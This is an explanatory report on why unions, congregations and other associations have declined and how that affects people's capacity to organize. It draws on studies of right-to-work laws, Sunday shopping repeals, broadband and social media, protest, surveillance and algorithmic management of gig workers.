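The Supreme Court extended the ban on compulsory union fees to all state and local government workers in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, objected to paying about $45 a month to a union whose positions he rejected. The court held that the fees violated his right to free speech because bargaining with a government is political.

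Within months of the ruling, the two largest unions affected lost nearly all of their roughly 200,000 fee payers. Membership fell much less. Public-sector union density fell by 1.8 percentage points in the seven years before the ruling (2010 to 2017) and by 1.5 points in the eight years after it. These national figures include many workers who already had the right not to pay, so losses could have been larger in states such as Illinois and New York. Some of those states also passed laws to help unions reach new employees.

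No government worker now has to pay a union, yet about nine in ten of those covered by a union contract are members. If workers acted purely out of self-interest, far fewer would likely belong. Some may stay for legal help or insurance, some out of loyalty, and some because they never got around to leaving. The figure also leaves out workplaces where so few people were willing to join that no union formed.

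Evidence on right-to-work laws is more mixed. States with these laws have low union density, but some had weak unions before passing the laws. Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd (2021) compared trends in states that adopted the laws after 2011 and found that union density and wages fell.

Right-to-work laws can hurt a union's finances even when most members stay. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, examined eight large unions in Michigan, which passed its law in 2012 and repealed it in 2023. The unions' combined revenue fell by nearly 10 percent from its 2011 level, and seven of the eight spent less on politics in the four years after the law passed. In Indiana, the head of the state labor federation said unions had moved money into recruiting and educating members.

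### The order ending federal bargaining

On March 27, 2025, President Trump excluded 40 federal agencies and subdivisions from the laws that let most federal employees bargain collectively (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Exclusions from the Federal Service Labor-Management Relations Statutes*, 2026). The law allows a president to exclude agencies whose primary functions include intelligence, investigation or national security. The March exclusions covered about two-thirds of the federal workforce, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. They included most of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mainly provides health care and benefits. Trump excluded more agencies in August.

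Federal employees can still join a union, but agencies excluded by the order don't have to negotiate with it. Many agencies also stopped deducting dues from paychecks. Within weeks, the American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, planned to lay off more than half of its staff. CEPR found that federal union membership was markedly lower in the last quarter of 2025 than at the start of the year. The sample is small, and the order may account for only part of the drop because mass layoffs happened at the same time.

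The unions sued and won several early rulings, but appeals courts have been less sympathetic. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out one order protecting bargaining because the unions had not shown they were likely to prove retaliation (Bloomberg Government, *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts*, 2026). More than a dozen House Republicans helped Democrats force a vote on restoring union rights to an estimated 1 million workers (Bloomberg Government, *Republicans Begin Bucking Trump on Government Union Rights*, 2025). The House passed the bill in December 2025, but it has not become law.

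By late November 2026 most of the order was still in force and the remaining cases were in court. A judge had ruled that the Department of Veterans Affairs must restore bargaining, but that ruling was on hold during an appeal. The judge said the department was subverting her rulings (Wagner 2026, *Judge: VA is "subverting" court order in union case*). The Bureau of Prisons was appealing a similar ruling (Wagner 2026, *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts*). Unions with lawyers and savings can contest such an order for years, but meanwhile they lose the income that pays for the legal challenge.

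### Voting on either side of a state border

States with strong unions vote more Democratic, but that could be because Democrats pass laws that help unions. To isolate unions' effect on voting, Feigenbaum and colleagues compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line in presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. Seven states adopted right-to-work laws during those years: Idaho, Texas, Oklahoma, Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin and West Virginia.

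Suppose the Democratic vote falls from 45 to 40 percent in an Indiana county after the state's 2012 right-to-work law, and from 45 to 43 percent in the Illinois county next door, where unions can still require fees. The estimated effect is the extra three points lost in Indiana. Neighboring counties usually have similar economies and populations, and a single county has little influence over state law.

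For most other outcomes, the researchers had no county data, so they compared whole states before and after the laws. That design is weaker because other things may have changed in a state at the same time.

| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share of presidential vote | Neighboring counties | Down 3.5 points |
| Turnout in presidential elections | Neighboring counties | Down 2.0 points |
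| Nonprofessional workers asked to register or vote | States | Down 11 points |
| Unions' share of campaign contributions | States | Down 1 to 3 points |
| Democratic share of state legislative seats | States | Down 5 to 11 points |
| Working-class share of state legislators | States | Down 1 to 3 points |

Democratic losses in the presidential vote are fairly well established, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 5.3 points. The effect on turnout could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points. Estimates for Senate, House and governors' races also show Democratic losses, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

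The fall in voter contact fits the idea that unions recruit people into politics. Professional and managerial workers, who are less likely to join unions, reported no clear change in contact. But the survey reached only 1,000 to 2,000 people nationwide in each election, so few lived in the states that changed their laws.

Lost contact alone probably can't explain a two-point fall in turnout. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite a review of 71 canvassing experiments in which contact raised turnout by about 2.5 points among the people reached. If 11 percent of workers lost equally effective contact, turnout among all workers would fall by only about 0.3 points. Requests from coworkers may work much better than visits from strangers, and members may influence their families. The true fall in turnout may also be smaller than two points.

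Only about 3 percent of state legislators came from working-class jobs in 2007, so a decline in their number that looks small is larger in relative terms. Unions can find capable members, encourage them to run, and supply volunteers and money. But the data cover only four separate years between 1979 and 2007, and the results for Congress are too imprecise to add much evidence.

### Whether the laws caused the change

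The seven states don't fit well with the idea that right-to-work laws are a symptom of union decline and pass only where unions are already weak. In the decade before the law, union density was nearly 20 percent in Michigan and over 15 percent in Idaho, though it was in single digits in Texas and Oklahoma. The counties that later came under the laws also weren't already drifting toward Republicans relative to their neighbors.

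Legislatures often pass several conservative laws together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Controlling for strict voter identification laws changed the estimates little. After controlling for other conservative model bills, the effect on vote share remained, but the effect on turnout shrank and became much less certain.

The timing of the laws raises another doubt, because four of the seven states passed theirs between 2012 and 2016, just before Trump won over many voters in the industrial Midwest. The effect on vote share remained when the researchers left out the 2016 election. But that check relies mostly on Idaho, Texas, Oklahoma and Indiana, since Wisconsin, West Virginia and Michigan had held no presidential election under their laws before 2016.

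Right-to-work laws may also have changed who lived in a county. *Workers, Wages, and Economic Mobility*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, also compares border counties and reports that right-to-work counties grew faster and had less childhood poverty. If newcomers leaned Republican, they could account for some of the change in vote share. Feigenbaum and colleagues got similar results after controlling for income, education and other county characteristics, so migration is unlikely to explain the whole change.

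### What members learn, and whose interests unions serve

The findings on turnout, voter contact and working-class candidates bear more directly on people's ability to act together than the fall in the Democratic vote does. Some workers never wanted their dues to support Democrats, and the laws let them stop paying, so a fall in the Democratic vote is not in itself a loss of that ability.

Surveys suggest that unions also affect what members know and think. David Macdonald (2021) found that union members know more about politics than similar nonmembers, and that the gap is larger among people with little formal education. Paul Frymer and Jacob Grumbach (2021) found that white workers who joined a union became less resentful toward Black Americans. Neither study fully rules out that people who were already changing were more likely to join.

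Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit (2017) addressed self-selection more directly in a study of attitudes to foreign trade. They compared workers who could choose whether to join a union with workers who could not, and estimated that self-selection explained at most a quarter of the difference in views between members and nonmembers. They also studied the United Auto Workers, which had opposed a trade agreement with South Korea but endorsed a revised version in 2010. Its members' views moved in the same direction.

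The union had changed its position because the revised agreement gave American carmakers better terms, but those terms did little for workers in other industries. Unions have often pursued similarly narrow interests. Some building trades unions long kept Black workers out, and police unions have protected officers accused of misconduct. But unions have also campaigned for higher minimum wages, which mostly benefit nonunion workers. Feigenbaum and colleagues found signs that states became less likely to set minimum wages above the federal level after passing right-to-work laws, although those estimates are imprecise.

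## Congregation decline and its measured civic effects

Far more Americans belong to a congregation than to a union, and congregations depend less than most other associations on educated, well-paid members. But they too have lost members since the 1990s. A natural experiment with Sunday shopping laws suggests that slightly fewer people vote when churchgoing falls. The effect on people's ability to organize is much less certain.

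### Belief, affiliation, attendance and membership

Religious decline can mean a fall in belief, affiliation, attendance or membership, and the last two are better guides to the organizational base. A man may believe in God and call himself a Methodist, but attend church only at Christmas and not be a member of one. Pollsters would count him as a believer and as religiously affiliated, but a minister looking for volunteers might never meet him.

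The polling company Gallup has asked about all four for decades.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Over 90% (1944 to 2011) | 81% (2022) |
| Have no religious affiliation | 2% (1948) | 24% (2025) |
| Attend services at least monthly | Over half (early 1990s to 2008) | 41% (2025) |
| Belong to a church, synagogue or mosque | 70% (mid-1990s) | 47% (2020) |

The affiliation and attendance figures come from Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels*, which also reports that 57 percent of adults seldom or never attended services in 2025. Christianity Today (2021) reported that the membership figure was the first below half since Gallup began asking in the late 1930s.

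Many people who don't attend services still believe in God. Shearer and colleagues found that Outsiders, the least engaged of their four groups, were as likely as other Americans to believe in God but less likely to attend. Membership is also an imperfect measure of attendance, since about one in ten nonmembers attends every week, according to Christianity Today's *1 in 10 Non-Church Members Still Show Up Every Sunday*.

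People exaggerate how often they attend religious services. The economist Devin Pope estimated from 2019 smartphone location data that about 5 percent of Americans attended weekly, while about 22 percent told pollsters they did. Surveys can still show a trend in attendance if people exaggerate about as much as they used to.

### A slower decline

Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 62 percent of adults were Christian and 29 percent unaffiliated in 2023–24, and that both shares had been fairly stable since about 2019. Thirty-three percent attended religious services at least monthly, a share that had stayed in the low 30s since 2020. These levels differ from Gallup's partly because Gallup interviews people by telephone, and some people may be more willing to report having no religion online than to an interviewer.

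PRRI, a research institute that surveys American religion, found that 28 percent of Americans were religiously unaffiliated in 2025, about the same as the year before, and saw little evidence of a return to church. The unaffiliated share in Gallup's surveys rose in 2025 after four years at 21 or 22 percent, but one year is too short to tell whether the decline has resumed.

Pew Research Center says further decline is possible because young adults are much less religious than their elders and no recent generation has become more religious with age. Among people with a highly religious upbringing, young adults are less likely than older ones to have stayed highly religious. In Gallup's 2025 surveys, 35 percent of adults under 30 had no religion, compared with 14 percent of those 65 and older.

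The losses also differ by tradition. Between 2007 and 2023–24, mainline Protestants (the older, generally more liberal denominations) fell from 18 to 11 percent of adults, evangelicals from 26 to 23 percent, and members of historically Black Protestant churches from 7 to 5 percent. Nondenominational churches grew. These churches can train leaders and lend out their halls, but like parents' groups that have left the PTA, they usually have no elected regional or national body to help them reach other congregations.

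Congregations may be losing some of their bridging ties too. The share of liberals who call themselves Christian fell from 62 to 37 percent over the same period, while the share of conservatives who do fell from 89 to 82 percent, so liberals and conservatives are probably less likely to meet at church than before. Racial mixing, however, may have increased a little. Sixty-six percent of people who attend services say most or all of their congregation shares their race or ethnicity, and 78 percent say this was true of the services they went to as children.

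Western Europeans are less likely to attend services than Americans, though many still call themselves Christian. In a 2017 Pew survey of 15 Western European countries, a median of 71 percent identified as Christian, but only 22 percent attended services at least monthly. Religion has lost importance quickly on both sides of the Atlantic. According to a Gallup report reprinted in Hinduism Today (2025), the share of Americans who consider religion important in their daily lives fell from 66 to 49 percent in ten years. In Greece it fell by 28 points between 2013 and 2023.

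Civic life can be strong even where few people attend church. Few Swedes or Danes attend services regularly, yet both countries have high rates of volunteering and strong unions. The United States has fewer such alternatives to congregations, especially for people without degrees.

### How congregations teach people to organize

Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, define civic skills as the communication and organizational skills that people need for political activity. Adults develop them at work, in voluntary organizations and in congregations. For example, a hotel cleaner who chaired her church's roof repair committee would have to run meetings, get quotes from builders and speak to the whole congregation about money. Her job gives her no practice in these skills, but she could use them all in a tenants' campaign.

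The three political scientists drew on a survey that screened more than 15,000 Americans and then interviewed 2,517 of them at length. They summarized the results for The American Prospect after the 1996 election. Well-educated people learn civic skills on the job. In both 1967 and 1990, people at the top of the income scale were three times as likely as those at the bottom to be active members of an organization. Churches gave people a more equal chance to practice civic skills.

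A blue-collar worker was more likely to practice civic skills in church than in a union. Unions taught the skills well enough, but few blue-collar workers belonged to one. Union density and church membership have both since fallen, so working-class Americans have probably lost some chances to practice these skills in both places.

Schlozman, Verba and Brady did not think churches could replace unions. A central purpose of unions is to represent people with little money, whereas churches have many other concerns, and in the 1990s the most prominent religious cause in American politics was opposition to abortion. A congregation might teach a cleaner to run a meeting without ever campaigning on her wages or rent.

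Congregations also differ in how much responsibility they give their members. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Verba, Schlozman and Brady found that Protestants got more practice in civic skills at church than Catholics, whose parishes tend to be larger and give the clergy more control. When a Baptist church that votes on its own budget closes, its members probably lose more of this practice than Catholics do when a parish of the same size closes, a difference that national attendance figures don't measure.

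Friendship within a congregation matters as well as practice. Biblical Recorder, a Baptist news outlet, reports that in a 2010 study by the sociologist Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam, one-third of weekly attenders with three to five close friends in the congregation were "extremely satisfied" with their lives, compared with one in five of those with no close friends there. The study measured satisfaction rather than collective action, but Putnam and David Campbell found a similar pattern for volunteering and giving in *American Grace* (2010). Having friends at church predicted both better than religious belief did. This fits McAdam's evidence on personal ties among the Freedom Summer volunteers.

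Surveys have found that weekly churchgoers are 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to vote than similar people who never attend. These comparisons could be misleading if sociable people are more likely both to join churches and to take part in politics. The repeal of Sunday shopping bans offers a better test of whether churchgoing itself affects political participation.

### What happened when shops opened on Sundays

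Many American states once had "blue laws" that banned most shopping on Sundays. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld such bans in principle but left room to challenge those that drew irrational distinctions. Arkansas, for example, let shops sell film and flashbulbs on Sundays but not cameras. Over the next three decades most states dropped their bans, some after losing in court and others by legislative vote.

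Gruber and Hungerman (2006), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, used these repeals to study what happens to churches when people have something else to do on a Sunday. They found 16 states with a clear repeal date, between 1955 and 1991. Ten of the repeals fell within the period of their main attendance data, which came from 11,720 Catholics and Protestants in the General Social Survey between 1973 and 1998. They compared the change in each of those states with the change over the same years in states that kept their laws.

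| Outcome | Change after repeal | States that repealed in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Share attending every week | Down 15% | 10 |
| Share never attending | No clear change | 10 |
| Membership in church groups | Down | 10 |
| Membership in other groups | No clear change | 10 |
| Yearly religious giving per household | Down $109, or about 25% | 3 |
| Church spending per member | Down 6.3% | Up to 15 |

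The 15 percent fall is relative, so about 85 of every 100 weekly churchgoers would still attend every week. The others mostly seem to have attended less often rather than stopping, since the share who never attended did not rise. However, the survey sampled different people each year, so Gruber and Hungerman could not track individuals.

Church attendance did not drop in the two years before repeal, which suggests that states did not repeal their bans because people were already losing interest in church. The effect also grew stronger when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. They also studied young people who had reported their churchgoing in 1979. After repeal, heavy drinking rose among those who had attended church relative to those in the same state who had not, closing about half the gap between the two groups. A general change in a state's economy or mood would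 probably have affected both groups.

The evidence on money is weaker. The giving figure uses data from only Tennessee, Minnesota and Texas, and it is not statistically significant under a stricter test that treats households in the same state as sharing the same conditions. The spending figure, which covers four Protestant denominations over 50 years, is more reliable, but churches can spend from savings, so it is only a rough guide to what members gave.

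The six comparison states in the attendance data had all repealed their own Sunday-closing laws by 1973. If their congregations were still shrinking as a result, the study would understate the effect of repeal. But Sunday shopping can't explain most of the national decline in membership. Gallup's membership figure stayed near 70 percent while most of the states in the study were repealing their laws, and it fell steeply only later.

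### From empty pews to lower turnout

Gruber and Hungerman then studied voting with the political scientist Alan Gerber. They used presidential election results from 1,585 counties between 1952 and 2000, and compared counties in states that had repealed their blue laws with others in the same region and year. After repeal, the share of the population that voted fell by about 1 percentage point. It had not fallen in the election before repeal. The drop is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it may be due to chance.

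Repeal cut churchgoing by roughly two and a half services per person a year. If that caused the whole fall in turnout, going from never attending to attending nearly every week would make a person about 20 percentage points more likely to vote. This effect is at least as large as the 10-to-15-point gap in surveys, which is surprising because the survey gap should overstate the effect if sociable people are more likely both to attend and to vote.

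The people who cut back may have been unusually dependent on church for reminders to vote. Repeal might also have reduced turnout in other ways, for instance by giving more people Sunday shifts and less time with their neighbors. The estimate is also imprecise, so the true effect could be much smaller. The study is good evidence that self-selection doesn't explain everything, but it is a poor guide to the exact size of the effect.

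Voting is also a weak measure of people's ability to organize, since a person can do it alone. Brady and colleagues found that voting, donating and volunteering depend on different resources. According to study notes on the paper at adambrown.info, interest in politics matters more than resources for voting, income matters most for donating, and civic skills matter most for volunteering. A fall in turnout could therefore understate what people lose when they stop helping to run a congregation. It could also reflect only the loss of reminders from the pulpit, while people keep their skills and friendships.

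### Whether secular groups have filled the gap

After the repeals, any increase in people joining other kinds of group was too small for the survey to detect. Gruber and Hungerman did find large increases in giving to nonreligious causes, although again in only three states. If people moved their donations but not their memberships, the change would resemble the wider shift from federations to professional advocacy groups.

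Some people have tried to build congregations without religion. Two British comedians started the Sunday Assembly in London in 2013, with songs, talks and coffee, and it spread quickly to other countries. *The Atlantic* reported that the number of chapters fell from about 70 to about 40 in the three years to 2019. New churches often fail too, but most can draw on an established tradition, and many get money or trained clergy from a denomination.

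Few of the unaffiliated belong to any organized secular movement. In Pew Research Center's survey, 29 percent of adults had no religious affiliation. This group included the 11 percent of adults who were atheists or agnostics, and most of the others in it described their religion as "nothing in particular". In a separate 2024 report, Pew found that this last group was less likely than religious Americans to vote or volunteer, while atheists and agnostics voted at rates similar to religious people. Education may explain part of the difference, because atheists and agnostics are more likely to have degrees.

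The people who rely most on congregations also have the fewest substitutes for them. Shearer and colleagues found that 24 percent of the Outsiders, about half of whom have no more than a high school education, attended services at least monthly. The Outsiders were less likely than Americans overall to volunteer or go to meetings. An organizer trying to reach them may find that a church is the only place where they regularly meet people outside their families and jobs.

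## Natural experiments and trials on the internet, social ties and protest

American clubs and unions had been shrinking for decades before most homes had a fast internet connection, so the internet can't have started their decline. It may have sped up the decline, or given people new ways to find one another. The evidence is easy to misread because studies measure different outcomes, including personal ties, membership in associations, and protest, and the internet could affect each differently. A woman might drop out of her local party branch once she can watch films online every night, but still see her friends on Fridays and join a march she read about on her phone.

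### Two broadband studies that disagree

Researchers in Germany and Britain used accidents in the design of old telephone networks to separate the effects of broadband from those of temperament, since outgoing people may want broadband for event listings and shy people may want it for games.

After German reunification in 1990, much of the east lacked telephone lines. The state telephone company installed an advanced kind of optical fiber in 213 areas, serving about 11 percent of eastern households. The fiber worked well for calls but couldn't carry DSL, which later brought broadband to most German homes over ordinary copper wires. Many households in the fiber areas therefore had only slow dial-up connections for years. The planners could not have foreseen this, because home broadband didn't exist when they chose the fiber.

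In *Surfing Alone?*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann followed just over 3,000 eastern Germans from 2001, when almost nobody had broadband, to 2008. They combined activities including going out, seeing friends and relatives, volunteering and taking part in politics into one index. People who had lived in the fiber areas were no less active than others in 2001. By 2008 they were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband, and their index scores had fallen by 0.11 standard deviations relative to other people's.

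If the lack of broadband caused that whole difference, getting broadband would raise a person's score by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly 90 percent of the population. That is hard to believe. The estimate is imprecise because the fiber changed so few people's access, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the separate activities and attitudes, only interest in politics clearly rose. The study better supports a weaker conclusion, that broadband did no great harm to social life in eastern Germany. Deutsche Telekom, the successor to the state telephone company, supplied data and some of the funding.

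British engineers designed their telephone network in the 1930s, when the length of wire between a house and the local exchange did not affect calls. It later affected broadband because the signal weakens as it travels along copper, and the first two kilometers cut the speed by about half. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2021) combined a map of the exchanges with surveys that had followed the same people since the 1990s. They tested whether membership changed differently near the exchanges after 2005, when broadband spread quickly.

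It did. The table shows the change for people who lived 1.8 kilometers closer to an exchange, a typical difference between households, and the German results for people who got broadband.

| Outcome | Eastern Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing friends | No clear effect | No clear effect (to 2008 only) |
| Volunteering or voluntary service groups | No clear effect | Down 10% |
| Political parties | No clear effect on political activity | Down 19% |
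| Trade unions | Not measured | Down 4% (weak evidence) |
| Overall measure | Up (weak evidence) | Down 5% |

The British percentages are relative. About 28 percent of people took part in at least one kind of organization that the researchers counted, so a 5 percent fall means between one and two people in every 100 stopped taking part or never started. Geraci and colleagues estimate the total loss at about 450,000 people, or less than 1 percent of British adults.

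In the British data, living 1.8 kilometers closer to an exchange raised the share of people who said they had broadband by only about 0.9 percentage points, which is puzzling because participation fell by more than that. Many people with slow lines also told interviewers they had broadband, so the true gap in access may have been larger. If it wasn't, the effect must have come mostly from faster connections among people who were already online, or from something else that changed near the exchanges. The researchers allowed for each person's fixed traits and for separate trends in each neighborhood. They also found no sign that membership near the exchanges was already diverging before 2005, which makes an unrelated local change less likely.

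Geraci and colleagues suggest that the two countries differed because people used the internet differently. In 2005 surveys, British users were more likely to shop and play games online, while Germans were more likely to keep in touch with others and follow public affairs. Germans were also already more active in associations. But those figures are for Germany as a whole, and the natural experiment covered only the east, where fewer people volunteered.

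A simpler explanation is that the German study couldn't have detected a change as small as the one in the British study. It had far fewer participants, and its separate estimates for volunteering and political activity are very imprecise. The British study is therefore the better guide to membership, although it covers only one country. Neither study found a clear effect on friendship.

### Trials that paid people to leave Facebook

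People use broadband for everything from email to films, so its overall effect may hide opposite effects of particular uses. Trials can isolate the effect of one use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users gained about an hour a day. Stanford Magazine's *All Right Now* reports that they spent more time offline instead of moving to other social networks. They watched more television alone, but also spent more time with family and friends.

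Facebook displaced some time with other people, at least among users who spent 15 minutes or more a day on it and were willing to give it up for a month. After the month off, participants also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Socializing might have risen more if whole groups of friends had left together.

Many of the same researchers ran a much larger trial before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, and published the results in 2024. People who stayed off either platform for six weeks took part in politics less, mainly because they did less online, such as posting about politics or signing petitions. The researchers found no clear effect on whether people voted.

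In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block the internet, but not calls or texts, on their smartphones for two weeks. They spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being outdoors. Many didn't keep the block on for the full two weeks, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. None of these trials lasted long enough to test whether people who spend less time online join a club, make friends there and become its treasurer, which can take years.

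### How a Russian social network helped start protests

In December 2011 Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Cities with more users of VK, the country's main social network, might have had more protests simply because their residents were younger or better educated. So in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) looked for something that had spread VK to some cities by chance.

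Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited other students there to join. They came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home joined early too. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011. Cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later had no such advantage, although they presumably valued education as much. The researchers compared 625 cities, controlling for the number of students each had sent in the earlier and later years.

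They estimated that 10 percent more VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. For example, in a city with 10,000 users and a 10 percent chance of a protest, another 1,000 users would have raised the chance to nearly 15 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before the network existed.

These figures are much less certain than they look. *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reports that the original analysis used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. The analysis controlled for each city's distance from both Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the link between students' home cities and VK use nearly vanished. The researchers attribute this to the technical problem of controlling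 for nearly the same thing twice. The link returned when they controlled for only one of the distances, or used driving distances to both cities.

Cities that sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have protests, whichever distances the researchers used. The claim that VK was the reason depends more on the choice of controls. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one corrected version, 10 percent more users could have raised the chance of a protest by about 2 to 20 percentage points.

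VK does not seem to have turned people against the government. If anything, the governing party did better in cities with more VK users, and political posts on VK were on average neutral or favorable toward the government. *Social media and protest participation* (2023), a later summary, explains that activists created VK groups for almost every city with a protest, where people could find out when and where to meet. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, which is what we would expect if people needed to be on the same network to coordinate. VK also had no visible effect until enough people in a city were using it.

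The Russian result is compatible with the Hong Kong experiment, in which some students became less likely to march when they expected a bigger crowd. Those students already knew where and when the annual march took place, while Russians had to organize a new protest.

*Facebook Causes Protests* (2021) found that Facebook also increased protest across many countries, with no sign that it displaced other political participation. An early summary of the VK research, FREE Policy Briefs' *Does Social Media Promote Protests?* (2015), predicted that social media would also increase volunteering and local community activity. The British data give little support to that prediction. People living near the exchanges still participated less in associations between 2010 and 2017, when most people had joined social networks, although the later evidence for voluntary groups is weak.

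### Gezi Park and the work that online movements skip

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements that grow easily online can miss the chance to learn how to work together. Before the internet, organizers needed months to prepare a large protest. For the 1963 March on Washington they had to arrange buses, food, toilets and a sound system for about a quarter of a million people. Doing this tedious work together taught people whom to trust, how to settle arguments and how to make decisions. Organizers can now gather a similar crowd in days without that experience. If their first tactic stops working, they may have no accepted way to choose another, a problem Tufekci calls "tactical freeze".

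Her main example is the occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which she visited in 2013. In late May a small group camped in the park to stop the government from building over it. Police used tear gas and burned the tents. Pictures of the raid spread on Twitter while most television channels ignored the story, and within days huge crowds forced the police to withdraw. Protesters then ran the park for two weeks, with a free kitchen, a library and a clinic. The Turkish polling company KONDA interviewed more than 4,000 people there and found that about four in five belonged to no party or association.

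In mid-June the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, agreed to talk, but the people in the park had not elected anyone to speak for them. The government first invited guests of its own choosing, then met a group that included members of Taksim Solidarity, a coalition of unions, professional bodies and other associations. It offered to wait for a court ruling on the building plans and to hold a public vote if the court allowed the plans. People in the park debated the offer in open forums but had no agreed way to accept it, reject it or make a counteroffer. Taksim Solidarity announced that the occupation would continue, and police cleared the park on June 15. Neighborhood forums met through the summer, but most faded.

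The protesters did save the park, and the government might have cleared it whatever they had decided. The internet does not fully explain their lack of leaders, because many of them distrusted leaders on principle, as did the people who joined Occupy Wall Street in New York in 2011. Activists had tried to run groups by consensus long before social media. Tufekci acknowledges this history, and argues that the internet now lets a movement become very large before it has to face the consequences of having no leaders.

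Hong Kong's 2019 protests are harder to fit into her account. For months, protesters with no central leadership used an online forum and messaging apps to debate and change tactics, moving from marches to strikes, blockades and consumer boycotts. The government withdrew the extradition bill that had set off the protests, but the protesters never found a way to negotiate over their other demands.

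### Lasting groups that began online

Organizers can also use online networks to build the kind of organization that the Gezi protesters lacked. In 2005 the Italian comedian Beppe Grillo started a political blog, and readers used the website Meetup to form local groups. These groups became the Five Star Movement, founded as a party in 2009. It won more votes than any other party in the 2018 election and was part of every Italian government from then until 2022.

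The economists Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found that broadband at first reduced turnout in Italian elections. Later the effect reversed, and the Five Star Movement attracted more support where broadband had arrived earlier. A study that ended in 2008 would have found only the fall in turnout. Apparently, a new party could still attract people who had withdrawn from the older ones.

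Members of the Five Star Movement met locally, but for years they had limited control over the party. Its founder, Grillo, owned the party's name, and a company run by his business partner managed its website and online votes. By 2024, about 15 years after it began, the party had developed a way to settle a dispute with him, and members voted to abolish the special post that gave him authority over its rules.

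### Governments that watch and censor

People who organize on a social network often do so where the police can see them. Enikolopov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because the 2011 protests took the Russian government by surprise. The government soon adapted. Durov said in 2014 that the security service had demanded personal data on people who ran VK groups supporting the protests in Ukraine. He refused, gave up control of the company and left Russia. Russian courts later convicted many people over posts on VK.

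China's censors seem to worry more about coordination than about criticism. In a 2014 experiment, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts wrote posts on about 100 Chinese social media sites and tracked which ones were removed. Censors were much more likely to delete posts about protests and other collective action, even those that supported the government, and often left up criticism of officials.

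Surveillance can also reduce street protest. Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments that bought facial recognition systems. Officials bought more of them after unrest. Later, conditions that normally favor protest, such as good weather, led to less protest in places that had more of these systems. The comparison accounts for many differences between places, but local governments that buy cameras may also strengthen their police in other ways.

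It is less clear whether being watched makes people give up or angers them. Hager and Krakowski, in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, studied secret police surveillance in communist Poland and at first concluded that it increased protest and reduced sabotage. After they corrected errors in their analysis, the increase in protest was no longer statistically significant, while the fall in sabotage became clearer. Polish officers had to follow people in person, so modern governments that watch whole populations cheaply may get different results.

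Governments can destroy associations as well as online networks. Hong Kong health workers, some of whom had organized through messaging apps, founded a union in December 2019 and went on strike two months later. The union dissolved in 2022, after China imposed a national security law on the city. But an association whose members know one another offline has some chance of continuing when a government blocks a website or reads members' messages.

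### Whether online groups have replaced associations

Niparko (2026), in *Bowling Online*, argues that Putnam's account of decline overlooks a civil society that has moved online. In a survey of 348 Americans in February 2024, 47 percent said they belonged to an online group, compared with the three in ten who reported belonging to any group in Pew's survey. But the online figure could include people who follow a page for selling used furniture, and it doesn't show how many of these groups choose leaders, handle money or ever act together.

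Niparko describes Akcja Demokracja, a Polish organization that used online campaigns to mobilize people against the erosion of the rule of law. But members of an online group who never meet may be no more able than donors on a mailing list to help one another through a long campaign.

The internet has probably modestly reduced participation in some associations, and it has helped produce protests and a smaller number of lasting new groups. There is little evidence that it has replaced what the older associations did. The British losses were largest in political parties and voluntary service groups, where people can learn to make decisions together, while the Russian gains were in protest turnout. A movement shaped by both changes may be able to gather a crowd before it has people who know how to negotiate for it.

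## Field studies of organizing under algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. A food delivery app, for example, offers each delivery, tracks the courier's phone, records customers' ratings and calculates the pay, and the courier may never meet a manager. Field researchers have found that algorithmic management gives employers new ways to keep workers apart and fight unions. Couriers and drivers have still organized many strikes, but they have found it much harder to build lasting unions that can bargain.

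### How the software can hinder organizing

An organizer can meet factory workers at the gate because everyone on a shift arrives together. Couriers are harder to reach because they log on at different hours and collect orders all over a city. Warehouse workers share a building, but software that gives each of them a separate stream of tasks leaves them little time to talk.

Companies can also use software to make individual pay offers. A courier who usually earns $80 on a Friday evening would lose $80 by joining a strike that night, or $120 if the company offered a $40 bonus for working. The bonus is a selective incentive, in Olson's sense, for not joining the strike.

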